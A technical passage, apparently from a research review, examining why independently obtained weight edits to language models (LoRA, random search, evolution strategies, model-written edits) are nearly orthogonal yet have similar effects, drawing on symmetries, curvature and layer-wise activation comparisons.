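The original singular vectors span the whole space, but y can still be nearly perpendicular to each of them. A vector spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.036 with each. A LoRA edit creates an intruder dimension when it contains a strong term σuvᵀ whose u resembles none of the original singular vectors.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruder dimensions among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. They found many in LoRA models, at ranks up to 16 for RoBERTa and up to at least 256 for LLaMA2-7B, and almost none in fully fine-tuned models. Changing the LoRA seed did not affect this pattern. At rank 2,048, an adapter for mathematics had no intruder dimensions and looked much like full fine-tuning.

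The RoBERTa models reached the same accuracy on their tasks with either method. After training on one task, the LoRA models were usually still better at predicting the kind of text RoBERTa had originally learned from. But when training continued through six tasks in a row, the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster, and each task added its own intruder dimensions.

To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strongest one in each matrix by a factor λ and left the other weights unchanged. In a LLaMA2-7B adapter for mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3 percent and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. Much of an intruder dimension's strength therefore contributes little to task performance, and its effects could not be detected from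 a task score alone.

Altaf has since found that full fine-tuning edits also have a few strong directions. In Qwen's instruction edit, the strongest direction accounts for 4.2 percent of the squared length, compared with 0.6 percent in a random matrix. But most of the squared length is in a long tail of weaker directions. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 directions, so it cannot have such a tail, and its strongest direction must account for at least 6.25 percent of the squared length.

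### Weight edits written by a language model

A language model can also edit another model's weights without gradient training. In November 2026, Hu, Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics this way (*Exploring Weight-Space Programming*). Astra could inspect the weights, compute changes in Python and run the smaller model up to 50 times per search. Three separate searches ended with edits to the same matrix, which writes the output of the feed-forward block in layer 23 to the residual stream.

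The edits had quite different forms. One changed 1,023 numbers in a single column and raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.45 points, from 8.35 to 37.80 percent. Another changed 1,981,083 numbers and raised accuracy by 27.30 points. A rank-one edit changed 1,037,572 numbers and raised it by only 5.00 points.

Searches without a random matrix can find edits that differ in form and size but produce similar gains. The study does not show that these edits are nearly orthogonal, because its main text gives no angles between them and the angles cannbe determined from the number of changed weights. With only three searches, all by Astra, it is also unclear whether the layer-23 matrix is special or Astra tends to look in the same place.

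The similar gains may also have a simple common cause. Hu and colleagues report that the original study of this method raised the same model's score from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, mainly by stopping repetitive reasoning that kept the model from finishing its answers. Stopping this repetition would explain why a version of the model edited for mathematics also gained 12.18 points on following instructions. Different weight changes could stop it, letting the model use mathematical skills it already had.

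In six of 16 searches across seven benchmarks and two model sizes, Astra could not confirm an improvement, so it kept the original weights.

### Random search around the original weights

The simplest way to make independent edits is to draw them at random. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a language model, tested thousands of these variants on a small set of problems, and combined the best 50 variants' answers to new problems by vote. The method mostly matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training compute. The share of random edits that improved performance on a task grew with model size, and the edits that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

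It seems unlikely that this could work. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random edit is almost exactly perpendicular to any useful direction. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, explain why the angle is misleading. For a small edit δ, the score changes by about a·δ, where a is the direction in weight space that improves the task fastest. If each coordinate of δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then a·δ has standard deviation σ‖a‖, whatever the number of weights D. The cosine between δ and a shrinks like 1/√D, but the length of δ grows like √D, so the two effects cancel. The best of N random edits has an expected gain of about

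σ‖a‖√(2 ln N).

Selecting for *a* does not, on average, move the weights along any direction perpendicular to *a*. More attempts therefore increase the expected gain on the chosen task without increasing accidental changes along an unrelated direction.

The theorem also implies an extreme case of near-orthogonality. Suppose two people search separately, each keeping the best of 5,000 edits to a model with seven billion weights. Both edits improve performance on the task only through their components along a. The expected cosine between them is 2 ln N / D, or 2.4×10⁻⁹. Random scatter in a space of that size is about 1.2×10⁻⁵, some 5,000 times larger, so the cosine can't show that the improvements have a common cause. Each edit is also about 20,000 times as long as a step straight along a with the same gain.

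The argument holds only for small edits. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the linear approximation worked at σ of about 10⁻⁴ on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At that scale, a vote among selected edits gained roughly 10 points on a yes-or-no reading test, but random search found nothing useful on a set of science questions. Gan and Isola measured the density of useful edits at σ = 10⁻³, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, so the linear theory may not fully explain their results. Much larger random edits are destructive. When Altaf gave Qwen3-0.6B a random edit equal in length to its post-training edit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

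It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from good edits and how much from voting. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains, then got similar ones without changing any weights. They added a fixed random number to the logit of each token, kept the best variants and took a vote over their answers. This raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while random weight edits reached 74.7 percent. They do not rule out useful edits near the original weights, but the gains from voting are weak evidence that such edits exist.

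*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests this more directly by checking edits one at a time. For each of 18 models, it takes the best 20 of 300 random edits on one set of mathematics problems and tests them on another set. On average, 20 percent of the selected edits still improved the model, and six of the models had none that did. Some random edits are therefore useful, though a few may have succeeded on the second set by luck.

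### How stable the useful directions are

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also asked whether each task has a fixed set of useful directions. They trained a small transformer on several tasks, trained it further on one until it forgot another, and then retrained it on the original mixture. The retraining gave them an edit known to recover the lost skill. They repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters on two small language models.

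The gradients for each task varied mainly along a few directions in weight space. Between 2 and 8 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the small transformer, and between 3 and 8 did for the adapters. But these directions changed quickly. In the transformer, the subspace they spanned at the start of recovery had an overlap of only 0.12 to 0.17 with the subspace they spanned 100 steps later, where 1 would mean no change. For the adapters, the starting subspace contained about 15 percent of the recovery edit, while the directions of the first ten training steps contained about 77 percent.

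A simple model shows why the direction moves. If the loss is quadratic, with a matrix H describing its curvature, then the gradient after t steps of ordinary gradient descent is

gₜ = (I − ηH)ᵗ g₀.

Each step multiplies the gradient by the same matrix, which changes the gradient's direction unless it points along an eigenvector of H. The full edit is the sum of these gradients, so it stays within a few dimensions but has no fixed direction. Two runs that see different batches would follow different paths, and their gradients could change direction differently, but Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did not compare the paths of separate runs.

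The low rank is less certain in large models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced the gradients with random vectors of the same length and estimated the rank again. The real gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random vectors for a Qwen model with three billion weights, but the estimates were almost the same for one with seven billion. The apparent low rank in the larger model could therefore have come from using too few batches.

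### Edits for different tasks are nearly orthogonal too

Edits for different behaviors do not usually have high cosines, which makes near-orthogonality less informative. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in turn on mathematics, web-style search, customer service for an online shop and instruction following. They isolated the change from each domain's reinforcement learning and found absolute cosines of at most 0.004 between domains.

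Wang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.98 in the same experiment when they measured edits from the original model instead. The model trained to follow instructions had started from the customer-service model, so its total edit included all the changes from the earlier stages. A cosine depends on which weights one subtracts, and a high value can reflect a shared training history.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) finds slightly more agreement between domains. Its reinforcement-learning edits for different domains changed many of the same weights, and the cosines between the edits on those weights were positive but modest. The paper randomly projects the edits to 256 dimensions before computing the cosines. This preserves cosines on average but adds an error of about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the method could not reliably distinguish a cosine of 0.004 from zero.

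Edits with almost no cosine similarity can look more alike when their subspaces are compared. Altaf used the overlap score to compare the edits' 16 strongest output directions. For Qwen, runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32 and runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22, while random subspaces would score about 0.04. Fine-tuning apparently uses some of the same directions whatever the data. But tasks can interfere even with little overlap. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's transformer, training on one task sharply reduced accuracy on others, even when the tasks' gradient subspaces overlapped by less than 0.10.

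In Altaf's experiments, runs on the same kind of data had cosines of at least 0.08, while runs on different kinds had cosines of at most 0.006. These values don't give a general cutoff for telling whether two edits do the same thing. The brain-activity adapters of Ying and colleagues computed nearly the same function with a cosine of 0.026, and successful random edits can have cosines near zero.

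Shared training text can also raise the cosine between the edits of models that learn different things. Qwen's edits from normal and scrambled Wikipedia articles had a cosine of 0.068, close to the 0.080 between two runs on normal articles. In another control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the preference data. The resulting model chose the better answer 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the two normally trained models did so 65 and 74 percent of the time. The control's edit had a cosine of 0.040 with the edit from the normal run that used the same pairs, but only 0.001 with the edit from the normal run that shared 16 percent of them.

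## Parts of an edit that do not affect behavior

Two different edits can have the same effect on a network because many weight settings produce the same behavior, a property called degeneracy. The angle between two such edits depends on how much of each edit is inert, meaning it does not affect the outputs.

### Symmetries of the architecture

Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. For example, a network with one hidden layer might compute f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way renumbers the hidden units without changing the output. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) also describes a rescaling symmetry. If we multiply every weight going into a hidden unit by a positive number α and divide every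 weight going out by α, the output stays the same because σ(αz) = ασ(z).

Attention layers have larger families of symmetries. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, and a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which determine what it draws. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that W_V and W_O affect the result only through their product, so replacing them with W_V M and M⁻¹W_O leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix M. LoRA's factors can be changed in the same way without changing the edit BA, but W_V and W_O are themselves weights of the network. Each M therefore gives a new edit that has no effect on behavior.

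Queries and keys have the same freedom in the original transformer. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so most choices of M no longer cancel. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a head of dimension d_h, the query-key freedom falls from d_h² numbers to d_h, while the value-output freedom stays at d_h². The only other symmetry of an attention layer is reordering the heads, except at exceptional weight settings.

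Reordering matters less for edits to one network than for networks trained from scratch. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that continuous symmetries create directions along which the weights can drift, whereas a permutation only relabels parts. Two fine-tuning runs start with the same ordering, and nothing in training pushes them to swap two hidden units, which would require replacing the weights of both.

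The continuous symmetries also cover only a small part of weight space. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of dimension 128, so the value-output symmetries give 32 × 32 × 128², or about 17 million, free directions. The query-key symmetries and the feed-forward rescalings add less than a million. Together these make up about 0.3 percent of the model's 6.7 billion dimensions, and a random edit would have about the same share of its squared length along them. This share is too small for exact symmetries alone to explain edits that are nearly orthogonal.

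### Input directions that the data do not use

Weights can vary much more if the outputs only have to match on inputs that actually occur. For example, if a ReLU unit is never active on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how the weights of two ReLU units can be mixed without changing the outputs if both units are active on exactly the same inputs. Two attention heads with the same attention pattern on all the data can be mixed in a similar way.

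In their account, the largest source of edit components that do not affect behavior is a layer whose inputs do not span the full input space. If the inputs have no component along some direction, changing how the weights act on that direction does not change the layer's output. Each such direction leaves one free weight direction per output. In a layer with 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, inputs confined to a 2,000-dimensional subspace would leave 560 × 2,560 free weight directions, or about 22 percent of the total.

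A small example shows what this does to the cosine. Take a layer with three inputs and one output, so that an edit is a single row of three numbers. Let every input be a multiple of e₁ = (1, 0, 0), and compare the edits

ΔW₁ = e₁ + 5e₂ = (1, 5, 0) and ΔW₂ = e₁ + 5e₃ = (1, 0, 5).

On the input (t, 0, 0), the edits e₁ + 5e₂ and e₁ + 5e₃ both add t to the output, so their effects are identical. The parts 5e₂ and 5e₃ have no effect because the input is zero in those coordinates, but they make up 96 percent of each edit's squared length. The edits have an inner product of 1 and each has squared length 26, so their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.038, and the angle between them is 87.8 degrees.

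A fairer comparison uses the output changes ΔW₁x and ΔW₂x. Their average inner product over the inputs is

E⟨ΔW₁x, ΔW₂x⟩ = E tr(ΔW₁ xxᵀ ΔW₂ᵀ) = tr(ΔW₁ Σ ΔW₂ᵀ), where Σ = E[xxᵀ].

Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Dividing by the corresponding lengths gives an input-weighted cosine:

cos_Σ(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = tr(ΔW₁ Σ ΔW₂ᵀ) / √( tr(ΔW₁ Σ ΔW₁ᵀ) · tr(ΔW₂ Σ ΔW₂ᵀ) ).

The weighted cosine equals the ordinary cosine when the inputs are equally strong in every direction. In the example, only the first diagonal entry of Σ is nonzero, and the weighted cosine is 1.

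Engineers who compress networks use the same weighting. Rounding weights to fewer bits is also an edit, and *QAM-W* (2026) proves that the mean squared error it causes in a layer's output is tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), not the squared length of ΔW. Here Σ is the second moment of the inputs, which equals their covariance only when the inputs average to zero. If the inputs have a large mean, an edit that responds to it shifts the output on every input, and a comparison based on the covariance would miss that shift.

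Real inputs are rarely exactly zero along a direction. Suppose the second moment in the example is 1 along e₁ and s along both e₂ and e₃. The weighted cosine is then 1/(1 + 25s), which is 0.8 for s = 0.01, 0.5 for s = 0.04, and 0.038 again for s = 1. So a part of the edit five times as long as the useful part is nearly inert only if inputs are quite weak along it.

An edit's effect on behavior also depends on the later layers, which may not respond to some output directions and may respond strongly to others. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a version of Σ that weights each token by the squared gradient of the loss at the layer's output, so tokens whose outputs hardly affect the loss contribute little.

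Ying and colleagues also compared how a single module's outputs changed on real inputs in their brain-activity adapters. The agreement between two seeds was 0.151, about six times the cosine of their weight edits, which is why Ying and colleagues advise comparing adapters on activations. The final predictions agreed far more closely than this, so most of their agreement must arise in later layers.

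Like the edits built from different random vectors, these edits are equivalent only on some inputs. On (0, 1, 0), the first edit in the example adds 5 and the second adds nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, tends to remove such responses during training. That argument is weaker for fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the whole matrix W + ΔW toward zero rather than back to W. In LoRA, it shrinks A and B, but only by about 0.2 percent over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient of 0.01.

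### Flat directions of the loss

The same idea extends from one layer to a whole network. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be all the weights after two different edits, and let δ = θ₂ − θ₁. For the adapters of Ying and colleagues, δ was 1.396 times as long as an edit, close to the √2 expected for perpendicular edits of equal length. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss" that measures how much such a step changes the outputs f on n inputs:

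L_B(δ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x; θ₁ + δ) − f(x; θ₁)‖².

The ordinary training loss is less suitable because two networks can have the same average loss while making different mistakes. The behavioral loss is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its first-order term vanishes, and for small steps

L_B(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An eigenvector of H with a small eigenvalue is a flat direction, along which the weights can move with little effect. For a single linear layer, L_B is exactly tr(δΣδᵀ), and the Hessian is 2Σ for each output. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes this relation between inputs and curvature. The input-weighted cosine is therefore a way of comparing edits by curvature, one layer at a time.

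Measurements of small networks in 2017 and 2019 found that the Hessian of the training loss had a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. *Position* (2026), which recounts that work, adds that a 2025 study questioned whether a single dominant subspace exists. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of a much larger model, with 120 billion weights. They found large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text, so the weights were not at a minimum of the loss for that text. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, a few large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest.

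They also tested whether the layers can be treated separately. For a random direction v in the weights of a small Qwen model, they compared each layer's part of Hv with the contribution from that layer's own weights. The average cosine was 0.31. It would be about 0.19 if all 28 layers contributed equally and independently, so the coupling between layers is nearly as strong as the coupling within them. Comparing edits matrix by matrix, even with the correct input weighting, therefore leaves out much of what determines their joint effect.

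The eigenvalues do not divide neatly into flat and stiff ones. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured how sensitive Pythia-1B's predictions are to changes in the weights of one attention head or feed-forward block when the model closes nested brackets. They found no gap in the spectrum. Lowering the curvature threshold for a stiff direction by a factor of 100 raised the number of stiff directions by a factor of about 16.

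That is roughly what a power law would give. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that the k-th largest curvature eigenvalue of a pretrained language model falls off as about 1/k², so lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 would raise the number of eigenvalues above it by a factor of 10. The paper estimates the average curvature at about 10⁻⁷ of the largest. Most directions are therefore very flat compared with the most sharply curved ones, but whether a particular direction counts as inert depends on how much change in the outputs one ignores.

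Flatness also holds only over a limited range. In each test, Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one component, at one stage of training, in 256 random directions and checked whether the predictions stayed nearly the same. When the moves were 2.5 percent of a typical weight's size, all 256 directions passed in 99.96 percent of tests. At 20 percent, all 256 passed in only 52 percent of tests. In the brain-activity adapters, the largest singular value of the edit was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the original matrix, which may be too large for the quadratic approximation to hold. Directions that matter to fine-tuning are not necessarily flat either, since work on model diffing has found a stiff persona subspace.

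Wide networks can tolerate random changes even without exactly flat directions. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that a random perturbation of fixed total length does less harm as a network gets wider. This is because a random d × d edit of length ℓ changes the output for an input x by about ℓ‖x‖/√d, while an edit of the same length aligned with x can change it by ℓ‖x‖. For d = 2,560, the random edit is about 50 times weaker, so a random part ten times as long as the useful part would change the output only about a fifth as much.

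### Counting the free directions

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It summarizes the degeneracy around a solution in one number, the learning coefficient λ. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the version of λ for a single trained network.

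When the loss is a sum of separate terms, each direction contributes according to how fast the loss rises along it:

| Loss along a direction w | Width of the region with loss below ε | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| No dependence on w | Does not shrink | 0 |

A model whose N weights are all constrained quadratically has λ = N/2. If N_free directions are completely free and the rest are quadratic, λ = ½(N − N_free), so 2λ is an effective number of weights. In a toy network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), moving to a solution that fixes three previously free weights raises λ by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

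Ji and colleagues illustrate degeneracy with a loss that depends on two weights only through their sum. If the target is shifted to 1, the loss is (u + v − 1)², and λ is 1/2 because only the sum matters. Starting from u = v = 0, the edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) both bring the loss to zero, and they are orthogonal. They differ by (1, −1), a direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss.

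The theory also gives a reason to expect trained networks to be degenerate. Bayesian learning weights every parameter setting by how well it explains the data. If two solutions have the same loss but different coefficients λ_a and λ_b, their log probabilities after n data points differ by (λ_a − λ_b) log n, in favor of the smaller coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this formula. With 1,000 data points, a coefficient difference of 3/2 favors the more degenerate solution by about 30,000 to 1. Gradient training is not Bayesian learning, so this ratio is at most suggestive for fine-tuning.

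Like flatness, the count depends on how large a change in loss, ε, one ignores. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, where both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. The quadratic term dominates when ε is much smaller than c⁴, giving a coefficient of 1/2, and the quartic term dominates when ε is much larger, giving 1/4. For a study of several seeds, they suggest setting ε near the variation between the seeds, so that differences of that size count as noise.

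Estimating λ for large models is difficult. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares estimates for Pythia models with how far the models can be compressed, and concludes that degeneracy matters more for compression than the curvature along the constrained directions. Ji and colleagues are more skeptical of the usual estimator, which samples weights near the trained ones. With standard settings, the estimator moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. When the settings were strict enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the assumptions put into it. Even a perfect estimate would only count the free directions, without identifying the ones along which two particular edits differ.

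### Where the inert parts come from

A free direction allows two edits to differ, but something still has to move the weights along it. Plain gradient descent does not. For one input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of xᵀ. After any number of steps,

ΔW = −η Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ,

so every row of the edit lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. In the example with inputs along e₁, gradient descent would find the edit e₁ in every run and never add 5e₂ or 5e₃. The cosine between runs would be 1. Using random batches would not help, because each example's gradient has the same form.

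*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this fact to train a network on one task after another, keeping each new update perpendicular to the span of earlier inputs. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves that such an update satisfies ΔWx = 0 for those inputs, so the layer's outputs on the old tasks do not change even though the update is useful for the new task.

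The gradient is also perpendicular to any continuous symmetry, since the loss does not change along it. The inputs from thousands of tokens may well span the whole space, in which case training can change the weights along every input direction. But the gradient is small along directions where the inputs are small. In linear regression, gradient descent takes about 1/s times as long to fit a direction with second moment s as one with second moment 1, so a short run hardly moves the weights along directions with small s.

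LoRA's random matrix A is one way around this restriction, because each row of the first edit is a combination of A₀'s rows rather than of the inputs. At rank 1 with A₀ = (1, 5, 0), training B on inputs along e₁ gives the edit e₁ + 5e₂. Only the e₁ component affects the output on these inputs, but B scales all of A₀, so the edit also includes 5e₂.

The optimizer can also add components to an edit that do not affect behavior. Suppose all inputs are multiples of (2, 1). The gradient then points along (2, 1) too, but Adam's first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient's coordinates and moves along (1, 1). About 10 percent of that step's squared length lies along (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to every input. The same rescaling can break methods that rely on keeping updates within inert directions. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) describes networks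 that learned three video games in sequence and forgot the earlier ones when Adam processed the projected gradients. Projecting after Adam fixed the problem. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) explains more generally that rescaling each coordinate and projecting onto a subspace do not commute.

Adam can also change where training ends up. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies linear classifiers that can perfectly separate their training data. Gradient descent approaches the separating direction with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length, whereas Adam on the full dataset approaches the one with the largest margin for a given largest absolute entry. For a single input (2, 1), these directions are (2, 1) and (1, 1). For a single input with many Gaussian entries, they are about 37 degrees apart. But two Adam runs with the same gradients would have the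 same inert parts, so Adam can make runs with different seeds diverge only by amplifying an existing difference between them. The order of the data can provide that difference, as in full fine-tuning.

Noise can also directly add parts to an edit that do not affect behavior. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model with four billion weights: GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and evolution strategies, which use no gradients. At each step, evolution strategies try 30 random changes to all the weights and move toward the ones that score better. On an arithmetic game, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent to 74.5 percent with GRPO and 75.1 percent with evolution strategies. The evolution strategies edit was 87 times as long as the GRPO edit, and the cosine between edits from the two methods was around 10⁻⁴.

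They explain the length with a random walk. If the reward did not depend on the weights at all, each step would be pure noise, and after T steps the expected squared length would be

E‖Δθ‖² = α²Td/N,

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of random changes per step. For 100 steps this predicts a length of 86.8, and they measured 87.3. Along a flat direction, gradient descent leaves the weights where they started while the random walk keeps drifting. Almost all of the edit from evolution strategies therefore appears to be drift that the task does not need.

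The cosine is harder to explain because it is about 100 times smaller than added noise alone would make it. If the evolution strategies edit were the GRPO edit plus noise, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011. Either most of the GRPO edit is also unnecessary for the task, or the two methods improve the model through different changes. GRPO ran with a variant of Adam on small batches, so its edit probably contains a lot of drift too.

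Weight drift that does not hurt performance on one task can still damage other abilities. After training on four tasks in sequence, the evolution strategies model had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen slightly to 78.3 percent.

Finally, runs may differ because their training data differ. If one run also trains on inputs along e₂ and another on inputs along e₃, plain gradient descent can produce the edits e₁ + 5e₂ and e₁ + 5e₃. The e₂ and e₃ parts are useful in training and seem inert only because the test uses inputs along e₁.

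### A common component in many orthogonal edits

In the examples so far, the edits share a part that does the work. For a large set of orthogonal edits, there is a limit on how large that part can be. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be orthogonal edits of length 1, and suppose each has cosine c with some direction g, also of length 1. A squared length cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖g − c(E₁ + … + Eₙ)‖² = 1 − 2nc² + nc² = 1 − nc².

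Therefore nc² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 1/√n. For n = 800, c is at most about 0.035, and every edit is at least about 88 degrees from g. The proof works in any inner product space, so it also covers the 800 orthogonal steering vectors discussed later, which are in activation space.

Suppose the behavior depends only on an edit's component along g. An edit whose cosine with g is 0.035 then has the same effect as an edit directly along g if it is 28 times as long. Many nearly orthogonal edits are therefore compatible with one effective direction, provided that the rest of each edit does not affect the behavior at that length.

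The limit is looser when the edits are only nearly orthogonal. If each pair has cosine ρ, their sum has length √(n + n(n − 1)ρ), and its component along g, which is nc, cannot be larger. This gives

c² ≤ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

As n grows, the upper bound on c approaches √ρ instead of zero. For example, the edits e₁ + 5e₂, e₁ + 5e₃, e₁ + 5e₄ and so on each have a cosine of √(1/26), or about 0.196, with e₁, however many edits there are. LoRA edits with a frozen random A also fit this pattern, with ρ = r/d and c = √(r/d).

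Averaging the edits can test whether their common component along g causes the behavior. The average of n orthogonal edits of length 1 has the same component c along g as each individual edit, but its length is only 1/√n, which is 3.5 percent of the original for 800 edits. If the component along g causes the behavior, the average should work as well as any single edit without being scaled up. Scaling it back to length 1 would multiply that component by 28 and could easily overshoot.

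Ying and colleagues trained 15 seeds, and the resulting weight edits were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.026 between pairs. The average of the 15 edits should therefore be about 30 percent as long as one edit. If the edits share a part that affects behavior, and the model responds to that part roughly linearly, the average should still produce most of the change in predictions.

A direction g always exists, so finding one is not enough to support this account. Any n orthogonal edits of length 1 have a cosine of 1/√n with their average, whatever their effects. Suppose a behavior depends on the sum of n weights, w₁ + … + wₙ, which all start at 0. Changing any one weight to 1 raises the sum by 1, and so does the average of those n edits. If the behavior instead depends on w₁² + … + wₙ², the angles are the same and each single edit still has an effect of 1, but their average has an effect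 of only 1/n.

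## How matching effects build up through the layers

Ying and colleagues' brain-activity adapters are nearly orthogonal as weight edits, but their predictions are almost the same. The researchers compared the adapters at every depth of the network, which let them see where the agreement appears.

### Fifteen adapters for one task

An encoding model predicts the brain activity evoked by a stimulus, such as a film clip. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the Algonauts Challenge, a biennial competition to build the best encoding model for a given dataset. The 2025 data came from four people who watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The model must predict the signal in 1,000 regions of each person's brain every 1.49 seconds.

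Ying and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni, a model with about 30 billion weights that takes in video, audio and text. They cut it off at layer 32 of 48 and added a linear readout to predict the measured signal from that layer's activations. They used rank-16 LoRA adapters to edit the attention matrices up to layer 32, and trained the adapters and readout together for 1,429 steps, one pass through the data. On a season of *Friends* kept out of training, the correlation between the predictions and the measured signal was 0.291 with the original weights and 0.326 with an adapter.

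They trained this configuration with 15 seeds, which gives 105 pairs of adapters. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.00024. To compare two adapters inside the network, they ran both on the same inputs, subtracted the unedited model's activations from each, and took the cosine between the two changes. The values below are averages over pairs.

| What they compared | Space | Agreement between seeds |
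|---|---|---|
| Weight edits | Weight space | 0.026 |
| Change in one module's output | Activation space | 0.151 |
| Change in features after 1 layer | Activation space | 0.355 |
| Change in features after 16 layers | Activation space | 0.595 |
| Change in features at layer 32, where the readout is | Activation space | 0.860 |
| Change in features at layer 48 | Activation space | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Change in predictions | Model output | 0.934 (correlation) |

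The random starting matrices keep the weight cosine near zero, but agreement between the edits' effects rises through the edited layers. It peaks at layer 32 and falls in the 16 layers above, which have no adapters. Training never ran those upper layers, so the loss could not push the edits to agree there.

The changes that agree are large. At layer 32, an adapter's change is 45 percent as long as the feature vector. The further rise to 0.934 may come partly from the readout, which averages features over periods of 2 to 64 seconds and then combines them linearly. Both steps can remove differences between seeds. Ying and colleagues used one shared readout for this comparison, so differences between readouts do not affect it.

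### Independent noise does not explain the rise

One possible explanation is averaging. Suppose each layer adds the same useful change in every run, plus random noise that differs between runs and layers. The useful parts add up in one direction, while the noise partly cancels. If a is the agreement after one layer, the useful part has squared length proportional to L²a after L layers, and the noise has squared length proportional to L(1 − a). The agreement is then

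La / (La + 1 − a).

With a = 0.355, this gives 0.815 after eight layers. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of independent noise at layer 1, which predicted 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8. The measured agreement was only 0.43 to 0.54, so they concluded that averaging does not explain the rise.

The check rules out this simple model, which predicts too much agreement. It does not rule out averaging altogether, because noise that is correlated across layers would cancel more slowly. This correlation is plausible because each layer works on activations that earlier layers have already changed.

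The later layers are harder to explain this way. An agreement of 0.595 at layer 16 means that the shared part of the change has about 1.5 times the squared length of the seed-specific part. At layer 32, where agreement is 0.860, the ratio is 6.1. The ratio grows by a factor of 4.2 between these layers, while the simple model, which assumes equal contributions from each layer, predicts a factor of 2. Over the first 16 layers, the ratio grows by a factor of only 2.7, while the model predicts 16.

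### A shared training target

All 15 adapters learned to predict the same brain recordings, which could be why their effects become more alike. An adapter in layer 30 can cancel an unhelpful change from layer 5, because training adjusts both to reduce the same error. The peak at layer 32 fits this explanation, since the loss depends on the activations there.

Ying and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would be to move the readout to another layer and check whether the peak moves too. They trained models with the readout at layers 30, 31, 33 and 34, but with only one seed each, so there were no pairs to compare.

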